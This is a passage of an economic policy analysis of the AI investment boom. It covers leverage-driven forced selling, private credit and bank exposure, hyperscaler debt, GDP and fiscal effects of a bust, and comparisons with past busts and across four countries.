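Investors who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell when prices fall. Suppose a hedge fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $300 million, so it holds $400 million of shares. Its leverage, the ratio of its holdings to its own money, is 4. If prices fall 10%, the fund loses $40 million, which leaves it with $360 million of shares and $60 million of its own money. Its leverage is now 6. To get back to 4, it has to sell $120 million of shares, a third of what it has left. The general rule is:

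Sales needed = (leverage before the fall − 1) × loss

A fund that has borrowed nothing doesn't have to sell after a loss, but a fund with leverage of 2 has to sell assets equal to its loss to return to that leverage.

Funds that need to sell assets quickly often sell government bonds because they are the easiest to sell. A fall in AI shares could therefore raise the interest that governments pay. Stan reports that hedge funds' equity positions and investors' margin loans (loans for buying shares) have grown since 2024 to about 15% of the GDP of advanced economies. AI companies make up around half the value of the S&P 500 index of large US companies, up from a quarter in 2022, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*.

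### Funds, insurers and banks

Private credit funds have moved into AI quickly. The July report cites an OECD estimate that AI's share of private credit rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. *All chips in!*, a Bank of England staff article, reports that Morgan Stanley expected private credit to supply $800 billion of the $2.9 trillion that AI infrastructure would cost between 2025 and 2028.

A fund like this can run short of cash even if no borrower defaults. Many have promised to lend to companies on demand, and Vamvakidis and Wu warn that borrowers could claim the money all at once when credit tightens. If borrowers claimed all of it, a fund with $2 billion of such promises and $0.5 billion of cash would have to borrow the other $1.5 billion, sell loans that few people want to buy, or stop making new loans. Some funds for individual investors had limited withdrawals by July 2026.

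Pension funds and insurers have bought more assets that are hard to sell, and they increasingly rely on the same asset managers. If those managers decide to sell, many institutions will sell the same assets at the same time.

Banks are further from the first loss, but they lend to the funds. In October 2025 the IMF put American and European banks' exposure to hedge funds, private credit and other non-bank financial firms at $4.5 trillion, about 9% of their loans on average, according to Hedgeweek's *IMF flags $4.5tn bank exposure to hedge funds and private credit*. At a few banks, this exposure was more than five times their capital, which absorbs losses before depositors do. If one of those banks lost 10% on this lending, it would lose more than half its capital.

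That would take very large losses in the funds. If a fund has borrowed half its money from a bank, the loans it has made must lose half their value before the bank loses anything. The $4.5 trillion also covers lending to every kind of fund, not only those that finance datacentres. Still, banks' margin for a severe shock has shrunk. In the IMF's latest stress test, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier.

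### Adding up the debt

The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds sold by investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). With chipmakers and datacentre operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government. The IMF puts the hyperscalers' share at 10%, probably because it defines the group or the period differently.

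The Bank also estimates the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) describes this sum as combining debt they have already issued with leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) lists the six companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX.

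The $4 trillion is what these companies could have to pay, so it is a poor guide to what anyone will lose. The hyperscalers will get something for most of the money, such as the use of a building or a delivery of chips, and they will pay it over many years. Some of the promises may also rule each other out. Meta's guarantee at Hyperion pays out only if Meta stops renting, so Meta can't owe both the guarantee and the rent for the years after it leaves. If the total includes both at full value, it is too high.

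A lender's expected loss is much smaller:

Expected loss = amount owed × chance of default × share not recovered

Suppose the hyperscalers had a 1% chance of defaulting in any year, which is high for companies with their ratings, and their creditors recovered half of what they were owed. Creditors' expected loss on the $4 trillion of commitments would be $20 billion a year. Shareholders could lose far more without any default. If a fifth of the commitments were for capacity nobody needed, the hyperscalers would pay $800 billion for very little.

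In another way the total is too low, because it covers only six companies. It leaves out the debts of neoclouds, developers and AI labs, which are the borrowers most likely to default, unless a hyperscaler has promised to pay.

The Bank of England has become more worried with each report. The December 2025 column comes from extracts of its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) in Newswav and Business Recorder's *UK banks can handle financial unrest amid AI fears*.

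| | December 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | AI infrastructure could cost over $5 trillion in five years | Forecast hyperscaler investment in 2028 is over $1 trillion, up from under $600 billion in December | Hyperscalers' potential exposure is just over $4 trillion |
| Borrowing | Large technology firms will raise about half their AI spending from outside, mostly as debt | Hyperscalers account for over 15% of new investment-grade bonds in US dollars by early May | Hyperscalers will sell over $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of the investment-grade total |
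| The Bank's judgement | Losses on lending could make a fall in AI shares more dangerous | The small stock of debt limits the risk, which is growing quickly | Stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread |

The July figure of 15% covers part of one year in the dollar market, while the November figure of 8% covers the whole year in all currencies, so the drop doesn't mean that borrowing slowed. A better comparison is with a Barclays projection in the July report, which put the hyperscalers' investment-grade borrowing for 2026 at $240 billion. The November borrowing figure is about a quarter higher. Part of the gap may come from SpaceX, which wasn't among the five hyperscalers counted in the July report.

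The Bank of England's change in judgement matters more than any of these numbers. In July the Bank was reassured by how little AI debt there was. By November its latest *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and the Bank's main concern was how the financing ties markets together. The European Central Bank gave a similar warning the same month, according to Schmedders.

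### October 2026

CoreWeave's shares fell 25% in a week in mid-October, in a small test of these links, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026). The price of insuring its debt against default rose above 1,000 basis points, or 10% of the insured sum each year. Investors usually call debt distressed at about that level. If bondholders recover 40% after a default, a common assumption, the price implies a default chance of about 17% a year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance also charge for bearing the risk.

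CoreWeave's shares and bonds kept falling despite its chief executive's assurances about its order backlog, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). Management said the $104 billion backlog could cover the company's debt commitments, but CoreWeave will receive part of that money only if it has the capacity and delivers the service. Nscale's contract with Anthropic has the same weakness.

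Phillips and Peck (2026) observed in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that many investors watch CoreWeave as an early warning for the rest of the industry. Some of the trouble reached other companies. Nscale put off its share sale until 2027. By late October, funds run by the bond investor Pimco had sold about half of the $18 billion they had put into debt for a Meta datacentre and the $10 billion for an Oracle one. Pimco made a profit on both, and prices fell afterwards. Schmedders attributes the fall to the huge supply of new bonds, so the fall is weak evidence that fear spread from CoreWeave.

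Share prices fell the most. Between June and mid-November, companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value. In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion, though prices then partly recovered. Forced sales by hedge funds cutting their borrowing made the falls worse.

The Bank found little effect outside the markets where the falls began, and the market for British government bonds kept working normally. French government bonds did come under pressure, partly because hedge funds cut their borrowing, but the Bank gave more weight to France's fiscal and political problems. Hyperscalers' October guidance still added up to at least $720 billion of investment for the year, and Anthropic went ahead with its share sale in November.

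One reason for the calm is that many investors hold only a little of CoreWeave's debt. In August 2026 the Fidelity Convertible Securities Fund held bonds with a face value of about $40 million, a little over 1.6% of its portfolio, so it would have lost less than 2% if they had become worthless. Blackstone, Magnetar, Carlyle and the Canadian pension manager CDPQ had taken part in an earlier $7.5 billion loan to the company, and large institutions like these can bear a loss of that size.

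October was a mild test, however, because investors were doubting a neocloud that already had a reputation for risk. Nobody has yet seen how markets would react if a hyperscaler that dozens of campuses depend on cut its spending by a third.

### How strong the case for calm is

The companies that owe most of the money can afford to pay it. Most hyperscalers have low debt ratios and credit ratings of AA− or above, according to the July report. Much AI debt runs for more than ten years, so borrowers don't have to refinance it during a bad year. If interest rates on new hyperscaler bonds rose by 3.5 percentage points, issuing $305 billion of them would add $10.7 billion a year in interest. That is about 1.5% of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to invest in 2026.

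The Bank's staff also modelled a slump in AI shares. In their scenario the American stock market falls 45% over six quarters, and the gap between interest rates on corporate and government debt widens by 3.5 percentage points. British banks would withstand it, because they have passed stress tests that were at least as harsh. That result depends on government bond markets continuing to work, as they did in the model, and the Bank says the consequences could be more serious if they didn't.

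This case is strong for hyperscalers in 2026, but it will weaken as they come to rely more on lenders (section 1). The long repayment schedule that helps the borrower also puts the lender at risk, because a datacentre that can't power or cool the newest chips may lose much of its value long before a 20-year bond is due.

The argument is weaker for riskier borrowers. At the end of 2025 AI companies made up only 1% of JP Morgan's index of high-yield bonds, those rated below investment grade. In the first half of 2026 they accounted for 41% of new American high-yield bonds, excluding those that replaced old debt. If that pace continues, a neocloud default in 2028 would hurt many more funds than one in 2026.

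### The missing figures

Nobody publishes a list of who holds AI debt once funds, insurers and vehicles have bought and resold it. The Bank warned in July that financial firms themselves may not know their full exposure. For example, a bank may know how much it has lent to a private credit fund but not that a third of the fund's loans depend on Oracle.

Several other figures would make the risk easier to judge:

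- how much banks have lent directly to datacentre projects, and how much against chips
- what part of the $4 trillion is debt, and how much falls due each year
- how much suppliers have lent to their customers, and on what terms
- which funds and banks have sold insurance against a default by a neocloud

The Bank is running an exercise with private credit and private equity firms to find out how stress would spread between them and the banks. Supervisors elsewhere could start more simply, by asking each large lender to list its exposure by the company that ultimately pays instead of the company that borrowed. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend limits on how much banks concentrate their lending in AI and private credit. These limits would miss much of the risk if they treated Meta, Hyperion and Sopaipilla as three separate borrowers.

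## Judging the effect on national growth and public budgets

A finance ministry needs to know what a halt in AI spending would do to national output, jobs and tax revenue. The national accounts are the best place to start, because they put an upper limit on how much growth can be due to the building itself.

### What AI spending adds to GDP

GDP is the value of what a country produces in a year. Statisticians usually calculate it by adding up spending:

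GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

They subtract imports because the other items include money spent on foreign goods. Suppose a company builds section 5's $50 billion campus in the United States and imports all $32 billion of its chips and servers. Investment rises by $50 billion and imports by $32 billion, so GDP rises by only $18 billion. The imports don't make the country poorer, because subtracting them only removes the part of the investment that paid for foreign production.

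*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), by three Bank of Italy economists, estimates how much investment in computers, related equipment and software added to US growth in the first nine months of 2025. This investment is about 4% of GDP. In the first quarter it added more than one percentage point to growth, but less than 0.3 points net of imported computers, many of which came from Mexico and Vietnam.

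| Quarter of 2025 | GDP growth, annual rate | Added by technology investment, after imports | Added by consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.6% | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Second | 3.8% | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |
| Third | 4.3% | 0.2 points | 2.4 points |

The paper puts technology's share of growth at around 20%, though its quarterly figures average closer to 15%. Consumer spending added about four times as much as technology. According to a widely repeated figure from the economist Jason Furman, 92% of the growth in demand in early 2025 came from information-processing equipment and software. That figure measures spending, so it includes money that went to foreign factories.

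These figures are only a rough guide to AI because they include ordinary laptops and office software and leave out datacentre buildings. They may also miss some of the profit that American chip designers earn on servers assembled abroad.

Finished datacentres add to GDP too, by selling computing. Carpinelli and colleagues think these sales could soon match the investment, because a new datacentre appears to earn back its cost in about a year. They compare a rack that costs $4.5 million to install with quoted rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. That is at least $10 per processor per hour, four times the break-even price in section 6. But these are list prices, and the calculation assumes that customers use the racks all the time. Nscale's contract with Anthropic (section 7) would bring in about $7.4 billion a year from a site costing at least $30 billion. At that rate, a year's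 sales would equal about a quarter of the investment, and the site would take more than four years to earn back its cost. Sales to other businesses raise GDP only if those businesses produce more as a result.

### What a halt would subtract

Growth depends on the change in investment from one year to the next, so AI spending doesn't have to fall to slow the economy. If it merely stopped rising, the United States would lose the 0.4 points a year that technology investment added on average in 2025. If it fell, the direct loss would be:

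Loss of GDP = fall in spending × share produced at home

The table assumes that Americans produce half of what the spending buys. It uses two figures for AI investment as a share of GDP, Epoch AI's 1.4% for early 2026 and the 3.6% average that Van Nieuwerburgh expects up to 2032.

| AI investment | Loss of GDP if investment is now 1.4% of GDP | Loss of GDP if investment has reached 3.6% |
|---|---|---|
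| Falls by a quarter | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Halves | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Stops | 0.7% | 1.8% |

If all the chips and servers came from abroad, the home share would be 36%, as in the campus example, and the losses would be more than a quarter smaller. The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. A complete halt at today's level would slow that growth but not cause a recession by itself, while a halt at 3.6% would remove most of a year's growth.

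Falling share prices could do more damage than the lost construction. Economists often assume that households cut their spending by about three cents for each dollar they lose on shares. If American households lost $10 trillion, they would spend $300 billion less, or about 1% of GDP. AI companies make up around half the value of the S&P 500 (section 10), so a loss of that size is plausible in a bust. Lower interest rates would offset part of the fall in spending, and electricians and power stations would become available for other projects.

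### The IMF's three scenarios

The IMF's main forecast is for the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that AI investment was the main reason the outlook improved slightly, with upgrades for suppliers of AI hardware such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the forecast already assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate.

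The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also assesses the risks to that forecast. The three AI scenarios below come from a Wall Street Journal report that 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) summarises.

| Scenario | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity boom | Companies use AI widely and produce more as a result | Strong growth with inflation under control |
| Supply bottlenecks | AI works as hoped, but chipmakers and other suppliers can't keep up | Higher inflation and interest rates and slower growth at first, with the productivity gains arriving later |
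| Bust | AI disappoints, or AI companies earn much less than expected, and investors lose confidence | American investment falls, Asian exports suffer, shares plunge and the dollar weakens |

The bust would cut global growth by up to 1.3 percentage points in 2028. The IMF says this is not a forecast and hasn't said which scenario is most likely. It adds that a loss of control over an advanced AI system or a devastating cyberattack could also destroy investors' confidence.

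A bust would spread in several ways, according to *IMF, 韓 성장률 3.3%로 상향…"세계경제 하방 리스크, 기술주 변동성 변수* (김, 2026). Companies would buy fewer chips and less equipment from abroad. Investors would put less money into the countries that make them and lose money on foreign shares they already own. Lenders everywhere would become more cautious.

The figure of 1.3 points looks reasonable for a severe case. BofA expects worldwide datacentre spending to reach $2.1 trillion in 2028, about 1.6% of world output. If companies spent half that, the direct loss would be 0.8 points, with no deduction for imports because one country's imports are another's exports. Falling share prices and tighter credit would only have to add another 0.5 points to bring the total to 1.3. If growth would otherwise have been 3.4%, it would drop to 2.1%, a bad year but much better than 2009, when world output shrank.

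In January 2026 the IMF estimated that an AI-linked market correction would cut growth by about 0.4 points, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. The larger October figure probably reflects a harsher scenario as well as a bigger boom, so it doesn't mean the risk has tripled.

The possible gain is also large. The IMF's managing director, Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, thinks AI could add about half a percentage point to growth each year over the next decade. That would leave world output about 5% higher, so a one-time loss of 1.3% would cancel less than three years of gains. But the loss would come all at once, while the gains would build up slowly. She told the IMF's annual meeting that expectations are too high for now and that some turbulence is hard to avoid even if the benefits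 eventually arrive.

### How weak projects can harm an economy

Building a datacentre campus adds to GDP whether the finished site will be busy or empty. The difference appears later, when the owner has to repay the loans. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2016), in *Does infrastructure investment lead to economic growth or economic fragility?*, argue that a country can therefore appear to prosper while its projects are making it poorer. If projects cost more than planned and earn less, borrowers can't repay their loans. Banks then extend the loans, debt grows faster than income, and less money is left for better projects.

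The evidence comes from 95 Chinese road and rail projects, worth $65 billion in 2015 prices, which planners approved between 1984 and 2008 with loans from the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank. After adjusting for inflation, the average project cost 30.6% more than its budget, and the median 18.5% more. These overruns did not differ significantly from those of 806 transport projects in rich democracies. China built faster, taking 4.3 years per project on average, compared with 6.9 in the rich countries.

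Traffic was only 5% below forecast on average, but about two-thirds of the 156 routes with traffic data fell short by an average of 41%. The rest carried 61% more than planned and often became congested.

Planned benefits were typically 1.4 to 1.5 times the cost. A 30.6% cost overrun and a 41% benefit shortfall would reduce a ratio of 1.45 to about 0.65, or 65 cents of benefit for each dollar spent. The researchers could compare actual costs and benefits for 65 projects. Benefits were less than costs in 55% of them, and exceeded costs by less than planned in 17%. The other 28% did at least as well as planned.

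The Yuanjiang–Mohei expressway in south-west China was among the worst. It cost 24% more than its budget, carried 49% less traffic than forecast, and charged tolls 53% lower than planned. It therefore earned about a quarter of the expected revenue, and its financial return fell from 1.1 times its cost to 0.2 times.

The evidence on individual projects is stronger than the economy-wide estimates drawn from it. Ansar and colleagues multiplied China's $29.1 trillion of investment between 2000 and 2014 by 30.6% and concluded that overruns had added $8.9 trillion of liabilities. But the $29.1 trillion is what China actually spent, so it already includes the overruns, and the correct figure at that rate is $6.8 trillion. Even that calculation applies the overrun rate for roads and railways to all investment, including houses, factories and machines. The study also judged most projects from their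 early traffic, and some routes may have become busier as the country grew richer.

### What has happened in China since

Ansar and colleagues predicted that China was heading for a national financial and economic crisis, probably with international effects, unless it built less and chose better projects. Ten years later, that crisis hasn't happened. China's official growth rate has slowed from almost 7% in 2016 to a forecast 4.5% in 2026, and none of its largest banks has failed.

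Some of the damage they described has appeared in China, mostly in housing. The developer Evergrande defaulted in 2021 with more than $300 billion of liabilities, and annual sales of new buildings had almost halved by 2024. Many local governments had borrowed for roads and other public works through companies they owned. In November 2024 the central government let them replace 10 trillion yuan (about $1.4 trillion) of these hidden debts with cheaper official bonds. In 2025 it also put 500 billion yuan into four big state banks.

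The crisis prediction has therefore been wrong so far, although it had no date and could still come true. The milder argument, that debts from poor projects slow an economy for years, holds up better. The paper itself suggests why a crisis might not follow. China's government controls most of the banks and many of the borrowers, so banks can extend a bad loan instead of demanding repayment. The cost then falls slowly on savers, taxpayers and companies that can't get credit.

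American AI lenders have less scope to do this, because investors trade and reprice many of the bonds every day. Losses on AI campuses would probably appear within months, so a sudden crisis would be more likely than in China, but losses would be less likely to stay hidden for a decade.

### The telecom bust and the Irish property bust

Two earlier busts did very different amounts of damage. When the American telecom and internet boom ended in 2000 and 2001, much of the new fibre was unused (section 6), and the S&P 500 eventually lost almost half its value. The recession was still one of the mildest on record, with output falling by well under 1% from peak to trough. Unemployment rose from about 4% to 6.3%. Shareholders and bondholders took most of the losses, and no major American bank failed.

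Ireland's property market collapsed from 2007. House prices fell by more than half, and unemployment rose from about 5% to 15%. Irish banks had lent heavily to developers and homebuyers, and had funded much of this with short-term loans from abroad. In September 2008, when foreign lenders lost confidence, the government guaranteed almost all of the banks' debts, worth about twice GDP. Rescuing the banks cost €64 billion, or nearly 40% of GDP. Public debt rose from 24% of GDP in 2007 to about 120% in 2012, and Ireland needed €67.5 billion of loans from other European countries and the IMF.

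| | United States, 2001 | Ireland, 2008 | AI boom in the United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took the first losses | Shareholders and bondholders | Banks and homeowners | Probably shareholders, then bondholders and private credit funds |
| Workers in the sector | A small share of the workforce | About one in eight worked in construction | A small share, mostly builders |
| Government guarantee | None of any size | Almost all bank debt | None for datacentres in general |
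| Central bank | Cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% in a year | Ireland used the euro, so it couldn't set its own rate | Free to cut, but inflation is above target |
| Public debt at the start | About a third of GDP | About a quarter of GDP | About 100% of GDP |

The type of lender probably matters most. A bank that loses its capital has to stop lending, even to shops and factories with no link to the boom, while a pension fund spreads the same loss over decades. Household debt also matters, because an Irish family with a large mortgage had to cut its spending at once when it lost a job.

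By these tests the AI boom is much closer to 2001. Few households have borrowed to buy datacentres, and banks mostly lend to AI through funds that would take the first losses. The resemblance will weaken if hyperscalers keep borrowing more and banks keep lending more to those funds (section 10).

However, governments have less room to respond than they did in 2001. America's public debt is about three times as large relative to GDP as it was then, and the IMF doesn't expect American core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, to return to 2% until mid-2028, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). If shares fell while prices were still rising quickly, the Federal Reserve would find it harder to cut interest rates as far as it did in 2001.

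### What a government could lose

Lost tax revenue is the largest cost for most governments, because revenue falls even if the state has put no money into AI. In the United States, capital gains tax brought in about $127 billion in 2000 and $49 billion in 2002. That drop was 0.8% of GDP, which would be about $250 billion a year at the economy's present size. If a bust also cut GDP by 2%, the federal government, which collects about 17% of GDP in tax, would lose roughly another $110 billion. The total of $360 billion would add more than one percentage point of GDP to a deficit already close to 6%.

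Corporate tax receipts might rise for a while instead. A 2025 law lets American companies deduct the full price of new equipment from taxable profits in the year they buy it. At the 21% tax rate, a profitable company that buys $32 billion of chips pays $6.7 billion less tax that year. If companies stopped buying chips, they would lose these deductions but still pay tax on whatever their existing datacentres earned, so the extra tax would not be a sign that the industry was healthy.

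A government can also lose money it has invested or lent. A state that owns shares in a campus bears losses first, along with the other owners. Loans and guarantees can draw the state into paying for an overrun, though they look safer. Suppose a government lends $16 billion towards two reactors with a budget of $20 billion, and the average nuclear overrun of 120% (section 2) raises their final cost to $44 billion. If the government refuses to help with the extra $24 billion, it may lose most of the $16 billion on unfinished reactors. If it agrees, it could end up lending more than twice as much as it planned. A lending agency should therefore set aside money for this from the start.

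The United States has guaranteed about $12 billion of loans for the Vogtle reactors. In November 2025 it lent $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that will supply power for Microsoft's datacentres. A federal loan can lower the cost of power from a reactor, but it also moves part of the risk from the power supplier to taxpayers.

A government may come under pressure to rescue a company even if it has made no formal commitment to do so. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips, then withdrew the idea after criticism. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because other companies would take the place of any that failed.

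When a datacentre owner goes bankrupt, its customers need not lose their service, because creditors can sell the campus to someone who keeps it running, as happened with many telecom networks. This is a good argument against rescuing the owner. The argument is weaker for an AI lab whose models the armed forces or hospitals depend on, and weakest for a large bank or an electricity utility, which a government can't let stop working even for a day. A treasury assessing its exposure should therefore identify the banks and utilities that would be in trouble if AI companies failed, since these are the most likely to need public money.

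AI could also reduce tax revenue if it succeeds. Georgieva advises governments to reconsider their medium-term budgets because AI may raise growth but reduce income from work, which many countries tax heavily. A budget that assumes both a productivity boom and unchanged tax revenue from wages is probably too optimistic.

### Four countries compared

The exposure figures below measure different things because the boom reaches each country in a different way. They help show where a loss would start, but they can't be used to rank the countries.

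| Country | What is exposed | Size, as a share of GDP | Main risk to the public budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI investment in early 2026 | 1.4% a year | Lower tax on capital gains and incomes |
| South Korea | Rise in the current-account surplus from 2025 to 2026 | 12.3% | Lower tax on chipmakers' profits |
| Saudi Arabia | State-owned datacentres planned by 2030 | 6–8% in total | Losses on the state's own investments |
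| United Kingdom | Investment that American technology companies announced in September 2025 | 1% in total | Loans for a nuclear station, and the effects of a financial shock |

South Korea is the most exposed of the four. According to IMF forecasts reported by 김, its current-account surplus (the amount by which its earnings from abroad exceed its payments) will rise from 6.5% of GDP in 2025 to 18.8% in 2026. Its exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier. South Korea and Taiwan account for 62% of net trade in AI computing hardware, while the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported AI equipment. South Korea therefore depends on a handful of American and Chinese buyers.

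Most of South Korea's extra income probably comes from higher chip prices, since the IMF expects its output to grow by only 3.3%. A fall in chip prices would therefore reduce profits and share prices more than output. Most households have not shared in the gains, according to *IMF raises Korea's growth forecast to 3.3%* (Jun, 2026), so they may also feel less of the loss.

The South Korean government would notice the effect quickly. Its corporate tax revenue fell from about 104 trillion won in 2022 to 63 trillion in 2024, a drop equal to about 2% of GDP, after a slump in memory chips and a small cut in the tax rate. Samsung Electronics paid no corporate tax in 2024. A government that spends the current extra revenue on permanent commitments would have to borrow after the next slump, so repaying debt or building a reserve would be safer.

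Taiwan depends even more on continued orders. Its surplus is about 22% of GDP, slightly larger than South Korea's, and the IMF expects its economy to grow by 10.7% in 2026 and 4.3% in 2027. Growth that fast means its factories are producing far more than before, so a halt in orders would reduce jobs and output as well as profits.

Choi Ji-young, an IMF executive director, says that building AI datacentres could take around ten years and that the projects are unlikely to falter within a couple of years, according to IANS's *AI boom sustains S. Korea's growth despite global headwinds* (2026). Executive directors represent member countries, and IMF staff are more cautious. Morningstar's *Asia's Uneven Economic Resilience Faces Stress Tests, IMF Says* (2026) reports that the staff name doubts about how long the AI boom will last as one of the main tests for Asian economies. A ten-year programme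 consists of many separate projects, and American developers have abandoned about a third of theirs before construction (section 4). If companies postponed the next round of projects, chip orders could fall within a year.

Saudi Arabia's risk is more direct because the state owns the investor, so it would bear any loss even without a rescue. In 2025 Humain, an AI company owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund, announced plans for 1.9 GW of datacentres by 2030. At $40–50 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $76–95 billion, or about 6–8% of GDP. The fund has more than $900 billion of assets and could absorb a total loss. But it needs money for many other projects, and the war in the Middle East has cut the country's income. The IMF expects the Saudi economy to shrink by 3.3% in 2026, and Xinhua reports that the IMF's forecasts for Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar are far worse. Humain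 may therefore build less than it planned, which would reduce both the risk and the hoped-for income.

The United Kingdom has few AI campuses, so cancelled projects would do little direct harm. In September 2025, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion over several years, a total equal to about 1% of annual GDP, and Microsoft has already cancelled one British project with Nscale. The larger risk is financial, because British pension funds and insurers own American shares and bonds, and a rush to sell could raise the interest rate on British government debt (section 10). A rise of one percentage point on £300 billion of new government borrowing would cost £3 billion a year.

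The Sizewell C nuclear station is the clearest example of the British state carrying construction risk. The government owns 44.9% of the project, and its National Wealth Fund has agreed to lend up to £36.6 billion, about 1.2% of GDP. Britain needs the station for its wider electricity supply, so an AI bust wouldn't cause a loss on it. But if costs rise above £47.7 billion, the top of the range in section 2, the private investors don't have to contribute more, and the government would have to choose between paying the rest and stopping construction. Any government that backs a reactor to supply datacentres could face the same choice, with the added risk that the datacentres close before the reactor opens.
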